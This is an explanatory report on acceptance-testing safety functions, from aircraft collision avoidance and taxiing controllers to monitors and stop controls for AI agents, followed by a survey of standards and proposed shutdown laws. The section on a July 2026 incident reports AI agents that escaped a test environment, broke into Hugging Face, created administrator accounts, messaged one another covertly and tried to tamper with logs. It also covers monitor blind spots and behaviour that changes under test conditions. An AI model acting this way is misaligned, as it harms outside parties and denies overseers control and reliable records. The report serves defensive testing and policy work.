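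*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) measured both misses and unnecessary activations for a related system on a small private aircraft, the Cessna 172. Once a second, the system predicts three escape routes: a climbing left turn, a straight climb and a climbing right turn. It compares them with a terrain map, and an autopilot takes over only when the last usable route is about to come within 50 feet of the ground. The autopilot then flies that route.

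The researchers measured protection by simulating 64,493 flights over flat and mountainous parts of southern California. They chose the position, speed, bank angle and wind at random, and a separate autopilot flew the aircraft towards the ground. The system took over in 49,804 flights and prevented a crash in 98.45 per cent of them.

| Escape route | Times used | Crashes despite take-over |
|---|---|---|
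| Climbing left turn | 7,337 | 3.4% |
| Straight climb | 598 | 2.3% |
| Climbing right turn | 41,869 | 1.2% |

The crash rate was higher in left turns, where the prediction software had also been least accurate in an earlier test on its own. Many of the 771 crashes happened at low speed over mountains, where the aircraft had little ability to climb.

The overall failure rate of 1.55 per cent would be too high for the compressor station. With so many trials, chance has little effect on this figure, but the simulated mix of speeds and terrain was not a record of real accidents. The researchers had also tuned the prediction software to match the simulated aircraft, so the test could not reveal differences between the simulator and a real Cessna.

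In one other flight, the system should have acted but did not. The researchers discarded this flight because it had started very close to the ground. Including it would barely have changed the result, but in an acceptance test, the criteria for such exclusions should be set in advance.

The researchers then replayed 8,241 segments of real Cessna flights, about 3,377 hours, to see when the system would have taken over. It would have done so at least once in 34 per cent of the segments, and about twice per flight hour. Most of these activations happened near runways, often while pilots practised landings. A few were reasonable responses to risky training manoeuvres, and others came from errors in the recorded positions.

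The system already ignored terrain warnings inside rectangles drawn around known runways. In one month's data, this reduced the share of flights with an activation from 60 to 34 per cent. Larger rectangles might prevent more of the remaining activations, but the system cannot prevent a crash inside a rectangle, because its warnings are ignored there. Hook and colleagues considered the protection exceptional but recommended further work on unnecessary activations. These were the system's main weakness, and a test that measured only prevented crashes would have missed them.

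### A learned taxiing controller

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) applied runtime assurance to a neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway using camera images. Conventional programs estimated the aircraft's distance from the centre line using satellite positioning, ordinary image processing and motion sensors. The system let the aircraft continue, slowed it or halted it, depending on where it was likely to stop. Slowing shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to correct its estimate, which reduced unnecessary stops.

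To test the monitors, the team deliberately trained networks badly. One was trained only on morning images and then steered the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and another was trained on afternoon images and steered at noon. In the demonstrations, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no failure rate, so the demonstrations support the design but don't establish a probability of failure on demand (PFD).

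The three estimates were also not fully independent. Image processing could reset the satellite-based position, and the motion sensors started from the best estimate of the other two. An error in the image processing could therefore spread to all three. An acceptance test could shift the image-based estimate by a few metres and check whether any monitor still detects the aircraft leaving the centre line.

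### When only a learned detector can see the hazard

The strategy fails if no simple path can detect the hazard. Satellite positioning can locate an aircraft on a runway but cannot detect a suitcase lying there. Cofer himself asks whether engineers can build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. At the station, a very small leak may not change the pressure enough to measure, so the detector may be the only path that can respond. The same problem arises with AI agents when no simple measurement separates a harmful action from a useful one.

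One reply is to divide the claim by hazard severity. The pressure trip is best at detecting large jets, which are the most dangerous leaks and which technicians cannot safely stage for the cameras. The owner could rely mainly on the trip for large jets and on the detector for small leaks, where the limit on misses could be less strict. This works only if small leaks are less dangerous, and they may not be in a closed building, which a small leak can slowly fill with gas.

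Engineers can also look for an indirect measurement. A conventional gas sensor detects only gas that reaches it, so it would miss a cloud across the yard. Several sensors around each compressor might cover the most likely places for a leak, but they would respond more slowly and leave gaps between them.

If there is no second measurement, the owner can reduce the hazard whenever the detector's output is doubtful. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a simulated taxiing aircraft that slows down when a program predicts that its vision network will fail. In two examples, the aircraft stayed safe with this protection but left the runway without it. The station could similarly run at lower pressure in fog. But safety would then depend on the program that recognises doubtful conditions, and the monitors that Dario and colleagues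 tested predicted the network's errors poorly.

A statistical monitor can offer a guarantee if it has enough examples of failure. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) combines such a monitor with a planner that always keeps an escape route available, such as abandoning a landing and flying into open space. For a permitted risk of δ, the monitor needs more than 1/δ − 1 recorded failures, which means at least 100 for a risk of 1 per cent. With fewer, it may have to raise an alarm every time to keep its guarantee.

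The guarantee also assumes that the mix of conditions stays the same. If a detector misses 5 per cent of leaks, collecting 100 failures would take about 2,000 representative releases, more than the 998 the owner wanted to avoid.

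## How can the monitors and stop controls of AI agents be tested?

An AI agent needs a stop control, which cuts it off, and a monitor, which determines when to do so. Engineers can test the stop control much as they test a shutdown valve, because it doesn't have to contain a learned component. The monitor is harder to test because it usually relies on a learned component, and because the agent's behaviour can change with each round of training.

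### The safe state of an agent

Suppose the compressor station's owner also uses an AI agent to manage maintenance. The agent reads inspection records, orders spare parts, pays suppliers and updates the maintenance schedule. It can also start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of the job. If the main program were ended, a sub-agent might keep placing orders, and a payment already in the bank's queue would still go out.

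The safe state of this invented agent therefore has five parts, each with its own check.

| Part of the safe state | How testers check it |
|---|---|
| The agent's process has ended | List the running programs from an account the agent cannot use |
| Its passwords and access keys no longer work | Try each one from another computer |
| No queued action goes ahead | Look in the bank's and suppliers' systems |
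| Every sub-agent has stopped | Compare the running programs with a record of all sub-agents started |
| Staff can finish or undo incomplete changes | Restore the last complete maintenance schedule |

Payments are the hardest part because, as Gulf News points out, a business that stops an agent still has to find out whether each payment is pending, completed or possible to cancel. The business can make cancellation easier by holding every payment for a fixed time, which has to be longer than it takes to detect a problem and stop the agent. If that can take 50 minutes, a one-hour hold leaves at least ten minutes to cancel the payment.

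Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026. According to Gulf News, the agency says emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the computers running their models, as well as stop the agents' processes. Cutting the link to the model can stop a sub-agent that is missing from the owner's records.

The NCSC also warned organisations not to rely on prompts alone, DIGIT reports. A prompt is a written instruction to the model, so telling an agent to stop works only if the agent complies, and the final element has to work even if it doesn't. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* says the aim is to be able to rapidly "pull the plug", but the owner has to set a time limit for "rapidly" before anyone can test it. The advice is interim, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*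 reports that formal guidance will replace it.

### The stand-down drill

A stand-down drill tests whether the agent reaches its safe state. Two articles proposed such drills in November 2026. One of them, Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, describes the drill as a check that an agent can no longer access systems or act after being ordered to stand down. Organisations should not give an agent system access until they are sure it will stop, so the first drills have to use test copies of the real systems. The drill should also cover agents working as a team, because testing one agent at a time can miss what they do together.

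Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, sets out the steps for a broadband company:

1. An authorised employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including some that wait in a queue.
2. The employee withdraws permission halfway through.
3. Someone checks independently that the queued actions and delegated tasks have stopped, the credentials no longer work and the logs recorded what happened.

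Tsipursky does not accept a green light on a dashboard as proof that a control works. The Buncefield control room, for instance, had an on-screen emergency stop button that nobody had connected to the valves.

He gives no pass marks. For the maintenance agent, the owner might require that no new action reaches an outside system more than 60 seconds after the stop order. Testers should give the order at awkward moments, such as just as a sub-agent starts or a payment enters the queue. These drills are easier to repeat than gas releases. If each takes half an hour, a computer could run 299 in just over six days, enough to support a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 for the stop control at 95 per cent confidence. As with the leak detector, this figure holds only if the drills resemble the situations in which staff will need to stop the agent.

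Tsipursky also recommends credentials that expire at a set time, with the same limits for any delegated task. Like a valve that closes when it loses air pressure, the agent loses its access unless the credentials keep being renewed. If they last 15 minutes, they stop working within 15 minutes of the last renewal, even if the command to revoke them fails. Testers can check this by disabling that command, stopping the renewals and trying the credentials 16 minutes later.

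The drill starts after somebody has decided to stop the agent, so it does not test whether the monitor would have detected a problem or whether staff would have acted on its alert.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident is a useful test case for monitoring because OpenAI's technical report gives times for the alerts and the shutdown.

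OpenAI used a conventional cybersecurity tool to monitor its research network while it tested its models. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, it also wasn't running its monitors for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers didn't intend. OpenAI had mostly used its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding work.

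| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | The cybersecurity tool reports unusual network activity | Staff trace it to a test and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert follows the failure of a shared service | Staff take the service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Tests resume | |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet | None recorded |
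| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None recorded |
| 19 July, 12:03 | The cybersecurity tool reports unusual account activity | Staff begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack | Staff block new runs of the test |
| 23 July | | Staff report that they have shut down all work using this family of models |
| 29 July | Staff find another saved version of the model | They shut it down |

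The alert came on 19 July, about eleven and a half days after the first internet access on 8 July, and concerned later activity inside OpenAI's network. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July, and its staff helped OpenAI make the connection by comparing stolen credentials.

After the alert, another 5 hours and 34 minutes passed before staff began stopping the runs, and the agents gained further access to OpenAI's research systems in that time. Stopping the runs did not remove the 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, so staff removed them in the first hours of 20 July. On 29 July, staff found a saved version of the model, which showed that the report of a complete shutdown six days earlier was wrong.

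The June alert reached people and they investigated it, so detection did not fail. Around 26 May, an internal team had also seen agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. But in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the significance of these messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts such episodes among the warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. An acceptance test therefore has to include the people who receive the alert, because the safety function fails if they let a dangerous run continue, even if the monitor worked.

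OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say that they worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing further that was important to their conclusions. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the analysis to 7–13 July. All three alerts in the table and the shutdown fall outside those dates, so the response times rely on OpenAI's own account. Just as a witness to a valve test at a process plant watches the valve close, a witness to an agent test needs access to the alerts, the staff's decisions and the record of the stop.

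Another laboratory, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), stopped its agents faster. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how staff noticed unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity test on 28 July. They ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. The comparison is rough because the evaluation had only 122 runs and the hour is counted from detection, but it suggests that an hour is a realistic time limit for stopping agents in a smaller operation.

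### Coverage, time to detect and time to stop

The July incident suggests three measurements for an acceptance test. The first is coverage, the share of an agent's work that the monitor can see. Suppose a monitor covers 95 per cent of runs and catches 99 per cent of the harmful actions in them. If harmful actions are equally likely in every run, it misses about 6 per cent of them. Catching every harmful action in the covered runs would reduce this only to 5 per cent, while extending the monitor to every run would reduce it to 1 per cent.

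The monitoring team can also easily overstate its coverage if it works from its own list of runs. Testers could start a harmless run without telling the team and see whether it appears in the monitor. They could also compare the team's list with the records of which computers were in use, which might reveal a forgotten version of a model.

The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

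Time to detect should run from the harmful action, just as the compressor station's 60 seconds run from the start of the leak. OpenAI's goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor surfaces a concern, which leaves out the time before the monitor looks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that, for its most sensitive work, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Together these limits make a response-time budget:

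| Step | Longest time allowed |
|---|---|
| From the harmful action to the monitor's next check | 30 minutes |
| From the check to the alert | 30 minutes |
| From the alert to the decision to pause | 30 minutes |
| Total before staff begin to stop the agent | 90 minutes |

Whether 90 minutes is short enough depends on how quickly the harm develops. In July, agents shared live Hugging Face credentials with one another 26 minutes after they first extracted data from its systems. A 90-minute response that began at the first extraction would have been too late to prevent this, but one that began when the agents first reached the internet, three days earlier, would have finished well before the credentials were shared. The owner should choose an early warning sign, such as any unauthorised network connection, as the event that starts the clock.

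The 30-minute rule might also have changed the decision on 27 June. Staff advised then that the run did not need to stop, but the new rule would have required them to show that the alert was false. Because the activity was real, they would have paused the run if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe enough. In critical cases, the new system can also stop the affected work automatically before anyone investigates, according to РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*. An automatic stop removes the 30-minute decision, but it also means that every false alarm stops work unnecessarily (a spurious trip).

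Tests of a stop control should measure the time until the last process stops, not the time until staff begin the shutdown. OpenAI is developing tools to halt runs by agent, task or type of work. An operator could test these tools by trying to stop hundreds of harmless agents in a drill.

The monitor can also fail. In October 2026, American agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommended that operators have a shutdown policy for monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A simple test is to switch off the monitor while test agents are working and time how long the agents continue.

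### Can the monitor recognise harm?

OpenAI tested its new monitors by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour from July. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents first accessed the internet about 76 hours before they extracted Hugging Face's data, so the 30 minutes are apparently counted from a later escape.

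A monitor that fails a replay is clearly inadequate, so a replay is a sensible first test. Passing is weaker evidence that a monitor works, because OpenAI's engineers had studied the July incident while improving the monitors. The replay is therefore more like testing an image classifier on its training pictures than on new ones. Diario TI also notes that OpenAI did the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

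A real incident in September was a fairer test, because a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The speed is encouraging, but one success is very weak evidence about how often the monitors would miss similar incidents. METR and Redwood Research also tested the safeguards for three weeks and found several weaknesses, according to РБК-Украина.

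To estimate a miss rate, testers need many separate harmful actions that the monitor's developers haven't seen. They can script a test agent to attempt forbidden but harmless actions, such as opening a decoy file, at times known only to the testers. They need the same number of detections as for the gas releases, and the result applies only to the kind of action tested.

OpenAI also checks for harmful activity that its monitors miss in live use. The first layer of monitoring consists of small programs called probes, which search for worrying patterns inside the model. A random 5 per cent of the activity they don't flag goes to a second layer for review. If the probes have missed k harmful cases, the chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which reaches 95 per cent when k is 59. Even if the sample contains no harmful cases, the probes could easily have missed a few dozen.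 The second layer is also an AI model and might not recognise the harm either.

Using the same model for the monitor and the agent can make this worse, because the monitor may overlook harmful actions that the agent wrongly considers acceptable. As with the station's camera and pressure trip, running the two on separate computers would not remove this overlap. Testers can measure it by giving the monitor actions that the agent has misjudged and counting how many it catches. A monitor that reads network records is partly independent of the model's judgement. The alert on 19 July came from a conventional tool of this kind.

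Unlike escaping gas, an agent might change its behaviour if it recognises a test. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into systems during a cybersecurity test could fall more than a hundredfold when the company used the software and instructions from its ChatGPT product instead of its research set-up. The experiment did not measure whether the models recognised a test, but it shows that good behaviour in the product set-up would have been a poor guide to behaviour in the research environment where the July incident happened.

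A scripted agent avoids part of this problem because it attempts the forbidden action however the test is set up. But it may be easier to catch than a real agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. The scripts should therefore include harmful actions with no stated intention.

The stop control is less affected by these problems, because revoking a credential should work whether or not the agent recognises the drill, provided the agent cannot restore its own access. Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra also found that agents had tried to tamper with logs, so testers should keep the records they rely on where the agents cannot change them.

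### Hold points before training

Acceptance tests before a product's release would have come too late in July, because the model responsible for most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The hazard began as soon as a capable model could use software tools, so the monitor and stop control needed to pass their tests before then.

OpenAI took a similar position on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical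 safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because more capable models behave in new and complex ways.

For the monitor and stop control, such a case could include the results of stand-down drills, staged harmful actions and coverage checks. It would also need to name the model versions and tools to which those results apply, because an agent's behaviour can change during training. According to OpenAI's data, serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply over the course of one training run that contributed to the July model. A monitor that passed its tests at the start of that run would have been monitoring an agent that behaved differently by the end, so a long run needs hold points.

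By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and another before public release. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a board committee may oversee them. As with the power stages of a new reactor, the developer largely decides for itself whether to proceed, so it should show outsiders the criteria for passing beforehand and the results afterwards.

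In August, OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards on smaller ones. This resembles testing an accelerator at low current, which did not reveal the faulty joint at the Large Hadron Collider. Small training runs may also miss problems, because OpenAI describes new and complex behaviour at each level of capability.

Restarting after an incident also needs a hold point. The October recommendations from NIST and the other agencies ask operators to confirm that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents. Senior leaders should also be satisfied with the risk, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. In July, OpenAI repaired the weakness it had found and resumed testing on the 7th, but agents reached the internet by another route just after midnight on the 8th. Repeating the earlier break-in would not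 have revealed the new route. Testers would have had to search for other routes before the restart, with the misalignment monitors running in case they missed one.

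## What do standards, laws and regulators require before operation?

As of December 2026, no law requires the full set of tests that a learned detector or an agent's stop control would need. European law comes closest, but its main duties for such systems do not apply yet. Standards bodies have published guidance and are still drafting requirements. American rules on shutting down AI models are only proposals. A published standard is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes it compulsory.

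### How ISO/IEC sorts uses of AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, gives the most detailed guidance on AI in safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces its text. At the time, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly prohibited it.

This table lists all of the document's usage levels, with invented examples.

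| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the compressor station |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | Leak detector that closes the valves |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make decisions automatically | Network that looks for faults in a pressure transmitter |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | Program that generates the valve logic |
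| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | Program that helps to design an alarm display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Learned controller that sets the compressor's speed |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated from it, so cannot affect it | Program that forecasts gas sales on its own computer |

Engineers also put the technology in one of three classes:

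- **Class I:** Engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** Existing standards cover only part of what it needs, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods for the rest.
- **Class III:** Existing standards do not cover it, and there are no known methods that would reduce the risk enough.

The document recommends applying the existing standards for Class I. For Class II, it recommends combining them with additional measures, such as further testing, monitoring and backup systems. It offers no method for Class III at any level from A1 to C. At level D, existing standards are enough for every class because the AI cannot affect the safety function.

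A single component can contain technology from several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

The station's detector is at level A1, but its class is debatable. An owner with 998 successful gas releases could argue for Class II, while an assessor who doubted that those releases resembled real leaks could argue for Class III. The classification contains no number that would settle the disagreement. If the station relied on the pressure trip instead, the detector would move to level C and the owner would have less to prove, but a Class III detector would still have no recommended method.

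At levels A1 to C, the scheme allows only AI that has finished learning before it enters service. A leak detector that kept retraining itself on the station's images while in service would not qualify.

As the certification company Nemko explains, a technical report gives guidance rather than mandatory requirements.

### The requirements still in draft

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to set requirements for this subject. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, it will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI used to develop safety functions. Companies will have to use it together with existing functional safety standards. DIN lists the requirements part as a project that began in February 2025. The part that gives examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial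 intelligence*.

A third edition of IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. IEC put a draft of the first part to a vote between February and May 2025 (IEC, 2025). The latest vote closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, 2026).

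The draft scope of BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* adopts the three classes. It covers Class I software, and Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It does not list Class III software. If the new edition comes out before TS 22440, developers of Class II software will have to wait for some of the requirements they must meet.

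A note in the draft also allows engineers to apply safety integrity levels (SILs) to the hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore advertise a computer as suitable for SIL 2 even though the neural network running on it has no such rating. The station's owner would need to check whether a certificate covers the computer, the network or both.

The new edition also sets levels of independence for people who carry out safety assurance. IEC lists new requirements in the software part for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that it has not broken something else.

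### Cars and aircraft

The car industry already has its own specification, ISO/PAS 8800. The vote on the final draft ended in October 2024 (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2024). Hawkins's example of a stop-sign detector follows this specification, but he derived the detector's 95 per cent detection target himself, so another developer could justify a different figure.

ISO has begun work on a full, multi-part standard to follow it. ISO's *Road Vehicles* lists the first part, on definitions and concepts, as a new project registered on 7 October 2026. The standard will cover AI errors that cause unsafe behaviour in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds.

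The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed learning assurance, which would require evidence about each stage of a neural network's development. Aviation software developers normally trace each piece of code to a written requirement, but nobody can do this for a network's individual weights. Under EASA's proposal, developers would instead define the operating domain, show that the data cover it, keep the test data separate, and check the trained network again once it is running on the aircraft's computer.

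EASA developed these ideas in concept papers and published formal proposals for comment in November 2025. The proposals cover AI that assists people or works alongside them. EASA did not propose a single detection rate for every use, so applicants would have to choose and justify their own performance targets.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is binding law and applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess many kinds of machinery themselves before sale. For some high-risk categories, they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has approved for this work.

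One of those categories is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions. The manufacturer must have a notified body examine a sample of the product, approve the company's whole quality system, or examine each unit. For some other categories, following a recognised standard can remove this obligation, but it does not for these components.

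The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so manufacturers are unsure whether the term includes a frozen model, meaning one whose training ends before sale. The station's detector is a frozen model.

On the narrow interpretation, a component is self-evolving only if it can keep changing after sale. The safety requirements support this interpretation because manufacturers must consider hazards that could arise later as the machine's behaviour evolves, and a frozen model's behaviour does not evolve.

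The broad interpretation covers any component whose behaviour developed through training. The Regulation's preamble supports this interpretation less directly. It justifies outside assessment partly by the opacity of these systems and their dependence on data, and both problems remain in a model that has stopped learning. If the training pictures left out fog, the station's detector will miss leaks in fog whether or not it continues to learn.

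ISO/IEC TR 5469 accepts only frozen models inside safety functions. If the narrow interpretation is right, outside assessment is compulsory mainly for components that this guidance already rules out, and the frozen models that companies are more likely to install would not need it on this ground.

The owner also has to establish whether the detector is a safety component of machinery. It might qualify if it is sold to protect people near a compressor, but might not if it protects the pipeline as a whole. If the Regulation applies, the manufacturer must also ensure that a software-based safety system records data about its safety decisions and keeps the data for a year. Those records would help investigators after a miss, but the Regulation sets no limit on the number of misses.

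### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest testing duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. One way a system can enter this group is as a safety component of a product that already needs outside assessment under certain other EU laws. In the version of the Act adopted in 2024, those laws include the machinery rules, so the meaning of "self-evolving" can also affect whether the AI Act's duties apply.

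A system can also be high-risk because of where it is used. The Act lists safety components used in managing and operating the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The station's detector probably falls into this category, since it protects people and equipment on a gas pipeline.

Providers must test high-risk systems before putting them on the market or into service, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. For the detector, a threshold might be a miss probability below 0.003 at 95 per cent confidence. The Act does not set the number, so a provider could choose a weaker threshold but would have to defend it as appropriate. Providers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

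The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. This requirement is harder to apply to a leak detector than to a robot, because stopping the detector leaves the gas flowing unmonitored unless the stop also closes the valves or hands over to conventional sensors. Testers should therefore press the stop button, simulate a leak and check that something still closes the valves.

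The procedure for showing that a system complies with the AI Act depends on why the system is high-risk. Providers of safety components for gas supply assess their own systems, without a notified body. For products under the machinery rules, the 2024 text of the Act adds its requirements to the existing assessment under those rules. Manufacturers need to check this procedure against the 2026 amendments.

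The Digital Omnibus amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Reason the system is high-risk | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Listed use, such as gas supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a regulated product | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

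If the station starts up in early 2027, its owner will not yet have to meet the AI Act's testing duties. Systems already in use when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

### Guidance for industrial plants

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published advice on adding AI to operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), named here after the American agency that led the work, recommends testing in this order:

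1. Start on equipment built for testing. Simple simulations are useful at this stage because engineers can repeat them quickly.
2. Move to a realistic system that is not in production, with real hardware connected.
3. Install the AI in the working plant only after enough testing elsewhere, and continue testing it there.

In this order, the station's detector would be tested first on recorded film, then in hardware-in-the-loop tests, and then in shadow operation. The agencies do not specify how many tests are enough to move from one stage to the next.

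The agencies say language models, which can invent plausible but false information, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. For other AI, they warn only that it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently.

The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. This advice is hard to apply to fast shutdowns. At the station, waiting for an operator to check a camera could use up the whole margin in the response-time budget. A conventional backup that acts automatically would suit the station better, and the agencies recommend that too. They say operators should set thresholds at which the plant returns to a system without AI, and that safety procedures should include ways to bypass or replace the AI.

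The document gives no values for those thresholds. Its fictional example, an AI system that predicts generator failures, has business goals of giving 30 days' warning, reducing downtime by 25 per cent and cutting maintenance costs by 15 per cent. But the example requires only that false alarms be "rare", which a tester would have to define before checking.

The agencies acknowledge that most AI standards were designed for office computing and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. Following their advice is voluntary.

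### Nuclear regulators

There appears to be no public case of a nuclear regulator accepting a learned component in a reactor's protection function. In 2024, the American, British and Canadian regulators published joint principles, which are not licensing requirements, in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators consider how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. They also recognise that an AI component's failure probability is difficult to estimate, and suggest designing the rest of the system to cope if the AI fails.

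A learned component would have trouble meeting the two requirements that British regulators apply to conventional protection software. Statistical testing might be possible, but reviewers could not analyse a network's weights as they would written code.

Reactor designers also need a learned detector less than the station's owner does, because conventional systems can already compare neutron levels, pressures and temperatures with fixed limits. The case for AI is stronger in maintenance and inspection, where a mistake would not necessarily disable the shutdown system.

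### California's shutdown proposals

The remaining rules concern frontier AI models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, but it does not require them to prove that they can shut a model down. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly.

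Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026, after AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked outside companies. His executive order asked state agencies for recommendations by 16 November, including on how to require a "kill switch" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The order did not itself require anyone to install one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

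State officials prepared the resulting report with advice from four outside experts. According to CalMatters, it recommends that developers of large AI systems show they can shut down their models in an emergency. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the proposals would also require companies to have "verified risk-containment protocols". Public summaries of the report don't specify a time limit for the shutdown or a number of successful trials.

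How much the demonstration proves would depend on those details. Stopping one idle model in front of an inspector would show little about a real emergency. A stand-down drill with busy agents and a preset time limit would show more, especially if it included a search for forgotten copies like the one OpenAI's staff found in July.

The report also recommends independent testing throughout a model's training and use. The state would license the auditors and might assign them to companies, so that developers could not choose lenient ones. Rif Saurous of the auditing organisation METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

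A separate recommendation would let the state order a shutdown itself. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the proposed conditions:

- Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control.
- The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court.
- Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed.
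- The state's emergency office would investigate afterwards and update its safety guidance.

These conditions are meant to limit unnecessary shutdowns, but the power would be of little use if the developer could not carry out the order. The demonstration is therefore the more basic requirement.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can start introducing bills on 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on shutdown authority.

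### The federal bills

Members of Congress have introduced several bills on the same subject. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* describes their position in early October 2026:

| Bill | Introduced | Purpose or status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Late July | Would make developers slow, suspend or shut down systems that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | 15 September | Would have NIST develop standards and guidelines for controlling AI agents |
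| AI Emergency Button Act, House version | 24 September | Its sponsor wants humans to remain in control of complex AI systems |
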